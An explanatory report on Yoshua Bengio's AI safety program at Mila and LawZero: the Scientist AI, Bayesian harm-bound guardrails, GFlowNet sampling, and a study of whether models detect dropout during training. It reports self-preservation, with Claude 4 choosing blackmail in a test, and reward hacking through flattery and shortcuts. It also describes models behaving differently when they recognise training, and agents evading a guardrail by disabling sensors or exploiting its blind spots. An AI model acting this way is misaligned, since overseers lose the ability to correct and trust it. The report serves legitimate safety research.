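# AI safety research at Mila: Yoshua Bengio's work on harm bounds and the Scientist AI

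## Safety research at Mila and the founding of LawZero

Mila is a non-profit institute for artificial intelligence research in Montréal. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is a computer science professor at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the field's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on deep neural networks, the technique behind today's AI systems. Since 2023 Bengio has focused his research on the safety of advanced AI, first at Mila and, since June 2025, at LawZero. LawZero is a separate non-profit that started inside Mila and has its offices in Mila's building.

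Most AI companies are building systems that plan and act for their users. Bengio proposes a system, which he calls the Scientist AI, that would only explain and predict the world, state how confident it is, and have no preference about outcomes. It would first serve as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the estimated risk of harm passes a threshold. For this to work, the system must be powerful enough to judge the AIs it watches and must not acquire goals of its own during training.

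### Bengio's change of course

For years Bengio played down colleagues' warnings about AI. Bengio (2026), in an open letter to AI researchers in the newsletter *Transformer*, attributes this to motivated reasoning. He could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm, so he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that others would fix it in time. He changed his mind after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, because the field had advanced much further than he had assumed and nobody knew how to control the systems that would follow. He told Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, that he had felt "desperate" at the time.

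Bengio first responded by campaigning publicly. In 2023 he was the lead signatory of an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for six months, but they carried on. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that Bengio then concluded that warnings were not enough and set out to build something himself.

### His diagnosis of current training

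In his September 2026 essay *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio traces the misbehavior of recent AI systems to the two stages in which companies train them.

In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to imitate a very large amount of human writing. The people who wrote it had goals, and a model that imitates them also reproduces some of those goals. Staying alive and keeping control of one's circumstances are very common themes in what people write, so imitation alone could produce behavior that looks like self-preservation.

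The second stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model produces an output, a person or program scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The score for a mathematics problem can depend on whether the answer is right. Much of what developers want from a chatbot has no such test, so the score comes from human raters or from an AI that predicts what raters would approve of. The training then rewards outputs for their effect on an evaluator. Flattery often scores better than an unwelcome truth, and a shortcut scores well if the rater doesn't notice it. Bengio adds that some intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and gaining control, help with almost any goal. A system that searches well for ways to score highly may therefore develop these aims even though nobody built them in.

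Bengio offers all this as hypotheses. He also says that words like "seek" and "try" are shorthand for what training has made likely and imply nothing about consciousness. The two causes, imitation and reinforcement learning, would lead to much the same behavior, so they are hard to tell apart. *Introducing LawZero* describes early on a test in which Anthropic's Claude 4 model could choose to blackmail an engineer to avoid replacement. The model may have been replaying a familiar human story, or reinforcement learning may have made it treat shutdown as an obstacle, and the test does not separate the two. The difference matters for the remedy, because a developer who gave up reinforcement learning but kept plain imitation would remove only one of the causes, while Bengio's design tries to deal with both.

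### Agents, priors and posteriors

The rest of the program depends on a few terms, which a weather forecast can illustrate. Suppose it rains on one day in five in a forecaster's town. Before looking outside, the forecaster gives rain a probability of 20%. This is the prior, the probability of a hypothesis before new evidence comes in. The forecaster then sees that the morning is cloudy. In this town, 80% of rainy days and 20% of dry days start with clouds. Out of 100 days, 16 are cloudy and rainy and 16 are cloudy and dry, so the chance of rain on a cloudy morning is 16 in 32, or 50%. This updated probability is the posterior. With many competing hypotheses, the Bayesian posterior is the full set of their updated probabilities.

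A weather forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 50% and announces 50% is only predicting. But viewers complain when rain catches them without an umbrella and rarely when they carry one unnecessarily, so the forecaster might announce 80% to reduce complaints. The forecaster is then acting as an agent, a system that selects its outputs to bring about outcomes. If the habit grew out of the complaints without the television station asking for it, it is a case of implicit agency, meaning goal-directed behavior that a system's designers did not specify. Bengio is concerned that in reinforcement learning, raters' approval can shape a model in much the same way.

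Agency comes in degrees, and LawZero's research page divides it into affordances (the means a system has to affect the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. LawZero plans to restrict affordances and goal-directedness while increasing intelligence as far as possible. Bengio compares the Scientist AI to a psychologist, who can study a sociopath without acting like one. It would treat what people write as evidence about people, rather than accepting it as true or imitating it.

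### From proposal to laboratory

Bengio first set out the idea in a May 2023 blog post on "AI scientists" that would only model the world and answer questions. A second post, in February 2024, developed it into a proposal for a "cautious" Scientist AI. That August, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) supplied some of the mathematics, deriving upper bounds on the probability of harm that apply even when the true theory of the world is unknown. A long white paper in February 2025 argued that the race to build general-purpose agents risks an irreversible loss of human control, and presented the Scientist AI as the alternative.

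The white paper has thirteen authors, several of whom appear throughout the program. Michael Cohen joined from UC Berkeley, Matt MacDermott from Imperial College London, and Adam Oberman from the mathematics department of McGill University in Montréal. Damiano Fornasiere and Oliver Richardson, who have since led much of the theoretical writing, are at LawZero.

LawZero (2025) announced its launch on June 3, 2025, with Bengio as president and scientific director and a technical team of just over 15 researchers. Mila had incubated the organization and became its operating partner. By July 2026, according to Patriquin, LawZero had about 40 staff, and its executive director, Sam Ramadori, expected 100 within a year. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the program's main theoretical paper, appeared in late June 2026. It contains a safety theorem for the Predictor, which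 is the core of the Scientist AI and gives the probability that a statement is true.

In January 2026 Bengio told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" and that he was very confident that AI without hidden goals is possible, though he admitted that few researchers who worry about catastrophic risk share this view. He still thinks that the wrong people could use a safe method to dominate others, and LawZero appointed a board that month partly to decide whom to work with and how widely to share results. The philanthropist Maria Eitel chairs the board, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari is a member.

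It is less clear what LawZero will eventually sell or give away. Its managers told Patriquin that their immediate aim is a guardrail for other companies' models, and that an entirely new model might come later. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

### Who pays for LawZero

Philanthropists paid for the first phase. LawZero's launch statement lists donors who gave money during incubation, but gives no total: the Future of Life Institute, Jaan Tallinn, Open Philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reports that, by LawZero's account, it had raised US$30 million at its launch and more than US$35 million by late August 2025, when the Gates Foundation added a grant of undisclosed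 size. "Raised" may include grants that the donors pay out over several years. Be Giant puts the launch funding at $40 million without naming a currency. This is probably the same US$30 million converted to Canadian dollars, about C$41 million or C$42 million.

The government money is much larger, but so far it is only a pledge. In a joint declaration in February 2026, Canada and Germany named LawZero's research as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The same month, the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to back the organization (Hemmadi, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand*, 2026). On September 16, LawZero (2026) announced a joint commitment of "up to" C$300 million.

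Press reports dropped the qualification. *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an AFP story in The Korea Times, says the two governments awarded C$300 million (US$216 million), and the newspaper's summary says LawZero received it. Seven weeks later, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Minister Solomon concludes visit to Germany to advance Canada's international AI partnerships* (2026) still referred only to "announcements" to invest. The safest reading is that C$300 million is a ceiling, and no public document shows how much of it LawZero has received.

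*Deutschland und Kanada wollen Entwicklung von KI "im Dienste des Menschen" vorantreiben* (AFP's German service, in Unternehmen-Heute) reports that Germany will contribute half, or 100 million euros, for research at a new German site. LawZero will open an office in Berlin and wants its own computing infrastructure in Canada. *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Riehl, 2026) names the data center companies Hypertec and 5C as partners for that infrastructure.

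If LawZero receives the full sum, it will be about six times what the organization had raised from donors by August 2025. This is slightly at odds with its stated reason for being a non-profit, which is to keep market and government pressure away from its research.

### Whether a model can recognize its own training

One experimental project in Mila's building does not directly concern the Scientist AI but is relevant to a problem in training and testing AI. If a model can tell training from real use, it can behave well during training and differently afterwards, so its good behavior in training is weak evidence of how it will behave in use.

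A model might detect the difference from the text it reads, for instance if a task looks like a test. Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, looked for a signal that does not depend on the text. All six authors, including Bengio, work at LawZero. They started with dropout, which some developers use during training to make a network more robust. Dropout sets a random share of the network's activations (the internal numbers it computes as it reads) to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Developers switch it off once the model is in use, so a model that could detect dropout would have a clue that it was being trained.

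The researchers compared dropout with Gaussian noise, which adds a small random amount to each activation and which developers sometimes apply when a model is already in use. They disturbed the activations at every layer, but only for the words of one chosen sentence, and then asked the model a question with two possible answers. Each experiment had at least 1,000 trials. The first version of the study covered Llama, Olmo and Qwen models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and a later version covered eight models from six families, the largest with 36 billion.

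In the simplest test, each model received two sentences and had to pick the disturbed one. With no disturbance, the models generally scored at chance, as they should. Once the disturbance was strong enough, every model scored about 80% or higher, and most scored 100%.

The researchers also tested whether the disturbance simply pulls a model toward the affected sentence whatever the question is, which could explain this result. They disturbed one of two sentences and asked something unrelated, such as which of them was about animals. The right answer was the undisturbed sentence about half the time, so a model that only followed the pull would have scored around 50%. Accuracy stayed above 95% over a wide range of disturbance strengths (for Qwen3-32B, dropout rates from 18% to 54%). For most models, the researchers also ruled out the explanation that the disturbed sentences just looked less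 probable. The ability appears early in training, with Olmo already above chance after pretraining, before the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

The models found it harder to detect a disturbance when they had nothing to compare it to. When shown one undisturbed sentence, no model reported a disturbance more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest strengths tested, most models reported a disturbance in at least 66% of trials with dropout and 95.9% with noise. Olmo was an exception and rarely answered yes. Fornasiere and colleagues attributed this to a late stage of its training, which made it reluctant to say yes when uncertain without making it less sensitive to disturbances.

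The result most relevant to safety is also the weakest, because a model would have to tell dropout apart from other disturbances to recognize that it was being trained. Without any examples, only two models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, got better at naming the right disturbance as it grew stronger. The same happened when the researchers used synonyms such as "masking" and "jitter" as labels, but not with any of 50 unrelated pairs, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate". Most of the other models could learn the distinction from labeled examples in the prompt. The two Qwen models learned it less well when the researchers swapped the labels, which suggests that they were already biased toward the correct ones. This is odd because, according to their technical documentation, none of the models had been exposed to either disturbance during training.

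These results concern only whether models recognize dropout when asked. A model might also notice dropout unprompted, take it as a sign of training and change its behavior, but Fornasiere and colleagues raise this only as a possibility. Developers can remove this clue by training without dropout, as many already do, but clues in the tasks themselves are harder to remove. The researchers cite Anthropic's reports that its recent models can distinguish training from deployment, and that most long coding sessions early in reinforcement learning showed awareness of a grader.

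## Bounding the probability of harm when the true theory is unknown

Developers mostly judge an AI's safety by testing it before release. Bengio calls such tests spot checks in his August 2024 blog post, *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. They can reveal a problem, but passing them is weak evidence of safety, because real use may differ from the test and the AI may recognize that it is being tested. He wants a guardrail to check every action when an AI proposes it. The true risk of an action depends on how the world works, which nobody fully knows, so his 2024 work looks for an upper bound, a number that can be calculated from data and is very unlikely to be lower than the true risk.

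### The guaranteed safe AI framework

The bound is one part of a larger framework. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which has Bengio among its 17 authors, gave the name "guaranteed safe AI" to designs with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, as far as the world model is right.

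"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers from level 0 (no guarantee) to level 10. Level 1 is ad hoc testing. Level 6 is a method that would cover every case if it ran forever. At level 8, the developer also knows how much remains unchecked after a finite time, and level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. According to the paper, a strong guarantee needs at least level 8.

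*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, which appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025, concerns the verifier. The verifier's world model is a posterior over many theories. Harm is an event that either happens or doesn't, and each theory assigns it a probability for any proposed action. The verifier compares a bound on that probability with a threshold. Bengio and his six coauthors assume a "Bayesian oracle" that supplies exact posteriors, and work out what a guardrail could do with it. Developers would need a process that generates data about harm, rather than a formal definition of it. The researchers leave that process to future work.

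### The most cautious plausible theory

The researchers imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, that member may be outnumbered. The committee can avoid underestimating the risk by adopting the highest estimate any member gives, because the correct estimate is among them.

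Some theories are more credible than others, and some conceivable theory always predicts disaster. The guardrail therefore has to weigh the probability of harm under each theory against how plausible that theory is.

The simplest result applies when the observations are independent draws from one unchanging source, like repeated rolls of the same die (i.i.d. data). For each theory, the guardrail multiplies the posterior by the probability of harm, then picks the theory with the largest product. After enough data, the probability of harm under that theory is at least as high as the true probability. This is because the posterior of the true theory approaches 1 and so eventually exceeds that of every other theory. If another theory still has a larger product, its probability of harm must be higher.

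The theorem doesn't give the amount of data needed, which is larger when the theories make similar predictions. An agent's observations are also rarely independent, because what it sees depends on what it has already done.

### When the data depend on past actions

A second result drops the assumption of independence. The true theory may then never become the most probable one, but its posterior probability is unlikely to fall close to zero. The proof tracks the reciprocal of that probability.

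For example, suppose a fair coin is tossed once and two theories about it each have a prior of 0.5. The true theory is that the coin is fair, and the rival is that it lands heads 80% of the time. The inverse of the true theory's probability starts at 2. If the coin lands heads, the true theory's posterior falls to 0.38 and the inverse rises to 2.6. If it lands tails, the posterior rises to 0.71 and the inverse falls to 1.4. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the average inverse after the toss is still 2.

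A supermartingale is a quantity that never rises on average. The researchers compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. Such a stock has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever rising twentyfold, because otherwise buying it would be profitable on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved the general version in 1939. Applied to the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior, his result means that the posterior has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below a twentieth of the theory's prior, however long the agent runs.

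This fact determines which theories the guardrail can safely ignore. The guardrail ranks theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The theories it keeps form the credible set, and the bound is the highest harm probability in the set. If α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set always contains the true theory, so the bound holds at every step and for every action.

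### A worked example

Suppose three theories started with equal priors of 1/3, and an agent now proposes an action.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.090 |

The products add up to 0.111, which is the average risk. With α at 0.2, the credible set contains A and B but not C, whose posterior is below 0.2. The bound is then 0.05, less than half the average, so using a credible set is not always more cautious than averaging. The theorem guarantees this bound with a probability of only about 40%, because an α of 0.2 is 60% of the prior.

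For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and α must be below 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.017. Theory C now enters the set, which raises the bound to 0.9. A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 10% would allow this one at the first setting and block it at the second.

The researchers also derive a weaker bound that needs no credible set. It divides the largest product by δ times the prior of the true theory, which here gives 0.09 / 0.0167, or 5.4. Since no probability can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative in this case.

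The problem gets worse with more theories. If a thousand theories start out equally likely, α must be below a thousandth of δ, so a theory with a tiny posterior probability can block an action.

### The exploding bandit

The researchers tested the bounds in a game small enough for exact calculation. In each episode, an agent pulls the arms of a ten-armed slot machine (a "bandit") up to 25 times, choosing one arm each time. Each arm has a known list of ten zeros and ones, and the machine has a hidden list of the same length. An arm's average reward is the number of positions where both lists have a one, and actual rewards vary randomly around it. The agent starts with 1,024 equally likely theories, one for each possible hidden list. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The arms with the highest average rewards are therefore also the most dangerous,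 which imitates a conflict between profit and safety.

Four guardrails each ran for 10,000 episodes at several risk thresholds. One used the rule for independent data, one used the credible set, and one used the average risk. The fourth used the true theory, which a guardrail would not normally know.

Even the cheating guardrail, which had almost no explosions at low thresholds, had many when it allowed a 10% risk per action. Twenty-five actions at 10% each give a 93% chance of an explosion, so an exact estimate for each action does not by itself limit the total risk. Averaging also prevented explosions at low thresholds but let many through at higher ones, and it generally yielded less reward than the cheating guardrail.

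With the credible set, the guardrail blocked almost everything when α was close to 0, so there were few explosions and little reward. It blocked very little when α was close to 1. Reward rose with α up to a point, but at the 10% threshold explosions eventually ended so many episodes early that reward fell again. At intermediate values of α, the credible set did about as well as averaging, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The rule for independent data, whose assumptions the game violates, was about as cautious as the credible set at low α.

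The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage over simple averaging. The guarantee also disappears at the less cautious settings. Each theory has a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is zero or less once α reaches 1/1,024, or about 0.001. The bound held much more often than guaranteed, but mostly because of the less dangerous actions. When an action had a 50% chance of causing an explosion, a large α usually gave too low an estimate.

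### Sampling theories with a GFlowNet

A computer can go through 1,024 theories one by one, but not through every theory about a power grid or an economy. A single theory is easy to score by multiplying its prior by its likelihood, the probability it gives to the observed data. Turning this score into a posterior requires dividing by the sum of all theories' scores, and there are usually far too many theories to compute it.

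Bengio's proposed solution is amortized inference, in which developers train a neural network once so that it can later approximate posteriors quickly. One way to do this is with a generative flow network (GFlowNet), which builds an object piece by piece, using the neural network to give the probability of each possible next piece. A GFlowNet learns to produce each object with probability proportional to its score, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning would push the network toward the object with the highest score. A guardrail needs this variety because a system that found only theory A in the example above would miss the danger in theory C.

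Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, gave the method what is now a standard training rule. For every sequence of steps from the empty starting point s₀ to a finished object x, it requires that

Z × P_F(s₁|s₀) × … × P_F(x|sₙ₋₁) = R(x) × P_B(s₀|s₁) × … × P_B(sₙ₋₁|x)

R(x) is the object's score, and Z is the network's estimate of the total score of all objects. P_F is the probability of each building step. P_B is the probability of each possible previous step, which is needed because the same object can often be built in several orders.

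Suppose theory A is a diagram with two arrows and a score of 6, and the scores of all theories add up to 10. The arrows can be added in either order, and P_B gives each order a probability of 1/2. The right side is then 6 × 1/2 = 3, so each order must have a probability of 3/10. Together, the two orders produce theory A 60% of the time, which is its posterior probability. Training adjusts the network to shrink the gap between the two sides on the sequences it samples. Whitammer and colleagues proved that if the gap is zero for every sequence, the network samples theories exactly in proportion to their scores.

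Researchers first used GFlowNets to propose molecules. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) then applied them to theories expressed as causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. The paper's system, DAG-GFlowNet, starts with no arrows and adds one at a time, leaving out any that would close a loop.

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023) treated a language model's reasoning in a similar way in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*. The unknown is the chain of thought connecting a given question and answer, and a GFlowNet learns to sample such chains in proportion to their probability. To show how this differs from reinforcement learning, they asked a model for random numbers up to 100. Reinforcement learning taught it to give valid numbers but left it strongly biased toward some of them, while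 GFlowNet training made the choice almost uniform. LawZero's later design uses amortized inference for its Explainer, the component that proposes unobserved statements.

Recent work has mostly applied GFlowNets to language models. *FlowRL* (2025) extends trajectory balance to long chains of reasoning, and *f-Trajectory Balance* (2026) generalizes it to a family of training rules. *GFlowPO* (2026) uses GFlowNets to search for better prompts. These methods are attractive largely because they find several good answers instead of one. To bound harm, a sampler must also get the probabilities right, including those of rare theories.

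### What approximation does to the guarantee

The theorems assume exact posteriors, but a trained network only approximates them. Causal graphs are a good place to measure the error because exact methods work for up to about twenty variables. *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) compared DAG-GFlowNet's estimates with exact probabilities on several small networks. DAG-GFlowNet did reasonably well in some runs on one network, Asia, but was generally unreliable, and the researchers left it out of their tests on large networks. Their own program, which samples graphs by making small random changes, quickly came close to the best possible accuracy. The researchers were comparing a 2022 system with their own, but DAG-GFlowNet still did poorly on problems much smaller than any a guardrail would face.

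*Causal Preference Elicitation* (2026) reports a more favorable result, in which graphs from a DAG-GFlowNet were a better starting point for a method that refines causal graphs. However, the experiment measured how close the graphs came to a reference graph, while a harm bound depends on whether the probabilities are correct.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* that a GFlowNet's sampling error is at most proportional to the square root of its training loss, the average squared gap between the two sides of the balance equation. Reducing the loss a hundredfold therefore reduces this limit tenfold. But the limit also depends on coverage, which is how often training visited the sequences where the two sides disagree. If training never visited some of them, the limit is infinite and a low loss doesn't guarantee a small error. Poor coverage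 is also a problem in practice. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) gives an example in which a GFlowNet may keep sampling a region it has already learned and misrepresent other high-probability regions.

For the guardrail, missing a single theory can matter more than a large average error. If the sampler never produces theory C, the bound in the worked example falls from 0.9 to 0.05. In the bandit game, 95% confidence requires an α of about 0.00005, and a sampler would need around 20,000 draws on average to produce a theory with that posterior once. The researchers acknowledge that approximating the credible set is much harder than approximating the posterior. They suggest steering the sampler toward cautious theories, but have not shown how well this works.

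Bengio hopes that more computing power will bring the estimates closer to the true posterior, without requiring unlimited data. More powerful AI would then make the guardrail safer, whereas in most catastrophe scenarios it makes matters worse. But convergence in the limit is only level 6 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. With any finite amount of computing power, some error remains, and an agent that searches hard for actions the guardrail will accept may find those whose risk the guardrail underestimates. Bengio lists this as an open problem.

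### Whether the true theory is among the candidates

Even with perfect computation, both theorems require the true theory to have a prior above zero. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft essay, makes this its main objection. Checking the condition would require verifying that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is the safety problem the bound was supposed to solve.

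The researchers give an example of what can go wrong when the true theory has no prior weight. A coin is fair, but the only theories with any prior weight are that it favors heads and that it favors tails by the same amount. The posterior then swings forever between near-certainty in one and near-certainty in the other. With independent data, the posterior does at least concentrate on the theories that best predict the observations, but these may still be badly wrong about harm.

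Dalrymple and colleagues answer the broader objection that the world is too complex to model. They argue that every safety method relies on some beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. They add that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model must be possible. This second argument is weaker than it looks, because the dangerous AI might have the accurate model while the guardrail lacks it.

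Including more theories makes it more likely that the true one is among them, but it also tends to make the guardrail more cautious. Priors must add up to 1, so a wider range of theories usually leaves less prior probability for the true one. Keeping the true theory in the credible set then requires a smaller α, which also lets in more alarming theories.

The proofs also require the theories to be countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This excludes, for example, a separate theory for every real number between 0 and 1. This restriction is milder, because all possible computer programs can be numbered this way, and any theory a computer can use is in effect a program.

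### Too much caution, and harm that goes unrecorded

A simple theory may fit any amount of data and still wrongly predict harm from a harmless action. The theorems limit how often the guardrail underestimates risk, but not how far it overestimates it, and in the bandit game the most cautious settings allowed the agent almost no actions. As a remedy, the researchers suggest a mentor who demonstrates safe behavior. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a related idea, an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its own plans look risky. The agent provably does almost as well as the best mentor in the long run, and its own plans do not cause any given kind of simple event before a mentor has done so. A version that a computer could run remains future work. Blocking an action can also do harm, so the guardrail in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*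 compares the risk of giving an answer with the risk of withholding it.

The last difficulty is that the data include only recorded harm. Suppose sensors at a chemical plant register leaks. One theory predicts actual leaks, and another predicts what the sensors will register. As long as the sensors work, both theories make the same predictions, so the data can't distinguish between them. If an agent disables a sensor and a leak follows, the record shows no leak, and the evidence wrongly favors the theory that predicts sensor readings.

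The credible set offers some protection because, with a small enough α, it very probably contains both theories as long as the sensors have never failed. If the theory about actual leaks also treats tampering with sensors as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. Once an attempt succeeds, the data no longer come from the theory the guardrail needs, so the guarantee no longer applies.

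## How the Scientist AI is meant to learn what is true

The harm bounds start from a posterior over theories and leave open how an AI would learn that posterior from human writing, which mixes fact, error and opinion. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design with two parts. A world model generates theories about what causes what, favoring those that are short and fit the data. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's posterior probability.

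The white paper uses the game of Go to explain this division. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large neural network. A system that has the rules can generate as many practice games as computing power allows. In the same way, the world model would generate artificial examples to train the inference machine, so more computing power could improve the answers without more real data. Bengio and his coauthors concede that this approach has mostly succeeded where the rules were given and done less well where the system had to learn them.

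The Scientist AI has three proposed uses. It could help scientists form hypotheses and choose the experiments that best distinguish between them. It could serve as a guardrail for AI agents. It could also help researchers find out whether a safe superintelligent agent is possible, a question on which an untrusted agent might mislead them.

### Limiting two of the three parts of agency

Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence together to pose a risk of loss of control. They define goal-directedness as preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs has no such preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if the developers count mistakes about cats double. A language model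 that has only learned the statistics of text isn't goal-directed in this sense, but anyone can make it act like an agent by putting a goal in the prompt and carrying out what it writes.

The design limits affordances by allowing the system to output only probabilities. It limits goal-directedness by training the system only to explain data and by keeping no memory between queries in which a goal could persist. In theory, removing either affordances or goal-directedness should be enough to make the system safe, but either restriction might partly fail. The limit on affordances is weaker, because people act on the system's answers.

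### Predictor, Explainer and scaffold

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* rearranges these parts and replaces the inference machine with the Predictor. The Predictor receives a statement, with any relevant context, and returns the probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the Predictor might assign a probability of 0.05. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements that may explain the data or support an answer. The scaffold is explicit code that queries the Predictor and decides what to release or do. Any agency the system needs belongs in the scaffold, where people can inspect it.

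The world model, previously a separate store of theories, is now largely implicit in the Predictor's answers, and the Explainer makes a few pieces of it explicit at a time. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls the Predictor the estimator and the Explainer the generator, and argues that only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as the estimator judges them impartially. This protects better against bad explanations than against missing ones, since an explanation that is never proposed can't affect the average.

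### One claim through the pipeline

The Flat Earth Society states on its website that "the Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²", which would explain without gravity why things fall. An ordinary language model would learn to predict the words of this sentence. The Scientist AI's training data would instead contain a record that the society made this claim in its FAQ in 2025, which is true whether or not the claim itself is.

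This rewriting is called contextualization. It uses plain factual phrasing only for direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements. It turns almost everything else into a record of who said what, where and when, including text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!".

The claim itself then becomes an unobserved statement, phrased as factually as a measurement. The Explainer must include it among the possible causes of the record, because people often say things that are true. It might also propose that the society's members reject gravity and need another explanation for why objects fall. The Predictor assigns each of these statements a probability. Upward acceleration conflicts with most of the other data, so its probability should be close to zero, which leaves the members' beliefs as the explanation for the record.

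The source's name and date help the Predictor weigh a record as evidence. Suppose a claim starts with a 50% probability of being true. If a careful laboratory is nine times as likely to publish the claim when it is true as when it is false, the laboratory's report raises the probability to 90%. If the Flat Earth Society is equally likely to publish it whether it is true or false, the society's statement leaves the probability at 50%.

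If someone flooded the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat", a language model trained on it to predict the next word would become more likely to say so. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, a system trained on contextualized data would instead learn from each copy mainly about the people who write such things.

A language model also assigns probabilities to wordings, so "yes", "certainly" and "that's right" split the probability even when they express the same answer. The Predictor instead estimates the probability that a statement is true. A user can still ask what a person would say by phrasing the query as a question about that person's words.

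Sorting the data may be harder than the rule suggests. The researchers give "The Earth orbits the Sun" as an example of factual phrasing, and LawZero gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer". Neither is a single measurement or a proof, and in the 2026 paper, the pipeline's designers can label some scientific statements as factual. Wrongly labeling a statement as factual would be a serious mistake, because the posterior treats every factual record as certain. The researchers suggest data-quality checks to catch such errors.

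### Direct answers and averaged answers

The Predictor can answer in a single pass through its neural network, which is fast but may be inconsistent with its other answers. It can also answer with the Explainer's help. Suppose one trial finds that a drug lowers blood pressure, and a user asks whether another trial will find the same. The direct answer is 80%. The Explainer proposes the unobserved statement that the drug really works. The Predictor gives this statement a probability of 60%, and gives the new trial a 90% chance of success if the statement is true and 10% if it is false. The averaged answer is

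0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

The direct answer of 80% is inconsistent with the Predictor's other probabilities, and the training objective should penalize such inconsistencies. Real questions have too many possible explanations to list, so the system samples several small sets of statements and averages over them. It can also show these statements to the user. They resemble the chain of thought of current reasoning models, except that each step has a probability and the probabilities must be consistent with each other.

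### What is proved and what is assumed

The researchers call the Predictor accurate if it comes close to the Bayesian posterior, which can itself be wrong when the data are poor. They require a training objective whose only optimum is the posterior. They assume that, with enough computation, training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on nearly all the questions it will get once deployed.

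From this assumption they prove that the Predictor will rarely assign a high probability when the posterior does not. For example, the share of questions on which the Predictor's probability is above 95% while the posterior's is below 90% shrinks toward zero. The proof is short, because any such question involves an error of more than five percentage points, and errors of that size are already assumed to become vanishingly rare. The result therefore depends mostly on the assumption. An objective can have a single optimum that training never finds, just as a GFlowNet can miss theories that its training never visited.

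Another result covers statements that the data settle, such as the logical consequences of what the system has observed. As data and computation grow, the Predictor should become as good at sorting these statements into true, false and unknown as a posterior based on unlimited data. The data must be informative, meaning that they eventually reveal everything about the true causes that observation could reveal, so endless photographs of one street would not be enough. As with the harm bounds, the true theory must also be among the candidates.

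The prior and the data determine the posterior probability of harm, though they don't determine whether harm will occur. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is below 5%" is therefore either true or false. If the Predictor's error is at most two percentage points, an estimate below 3% means the statement is true. The researchers leave measuring that error to future work.

The guarantee also allows the Predictor to be overconfident on rare questions, and an agent trying to get past a guardrail may seek out those questions.

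### When most text is hearsay

Outside mathematics and the sciences, almost every record would be only a report that someone said something. The Predictor might then never learn what factual phrasing means in politics or history. The researchers reply that the Explainer has to consider whether each reported claim is true, so the Predictor gets practice with factual phrasing in every field. They also expect facts to prevail as explanations because one fact, such as a compound having a certain property, can explain hundreds of reports by different people in different languages.

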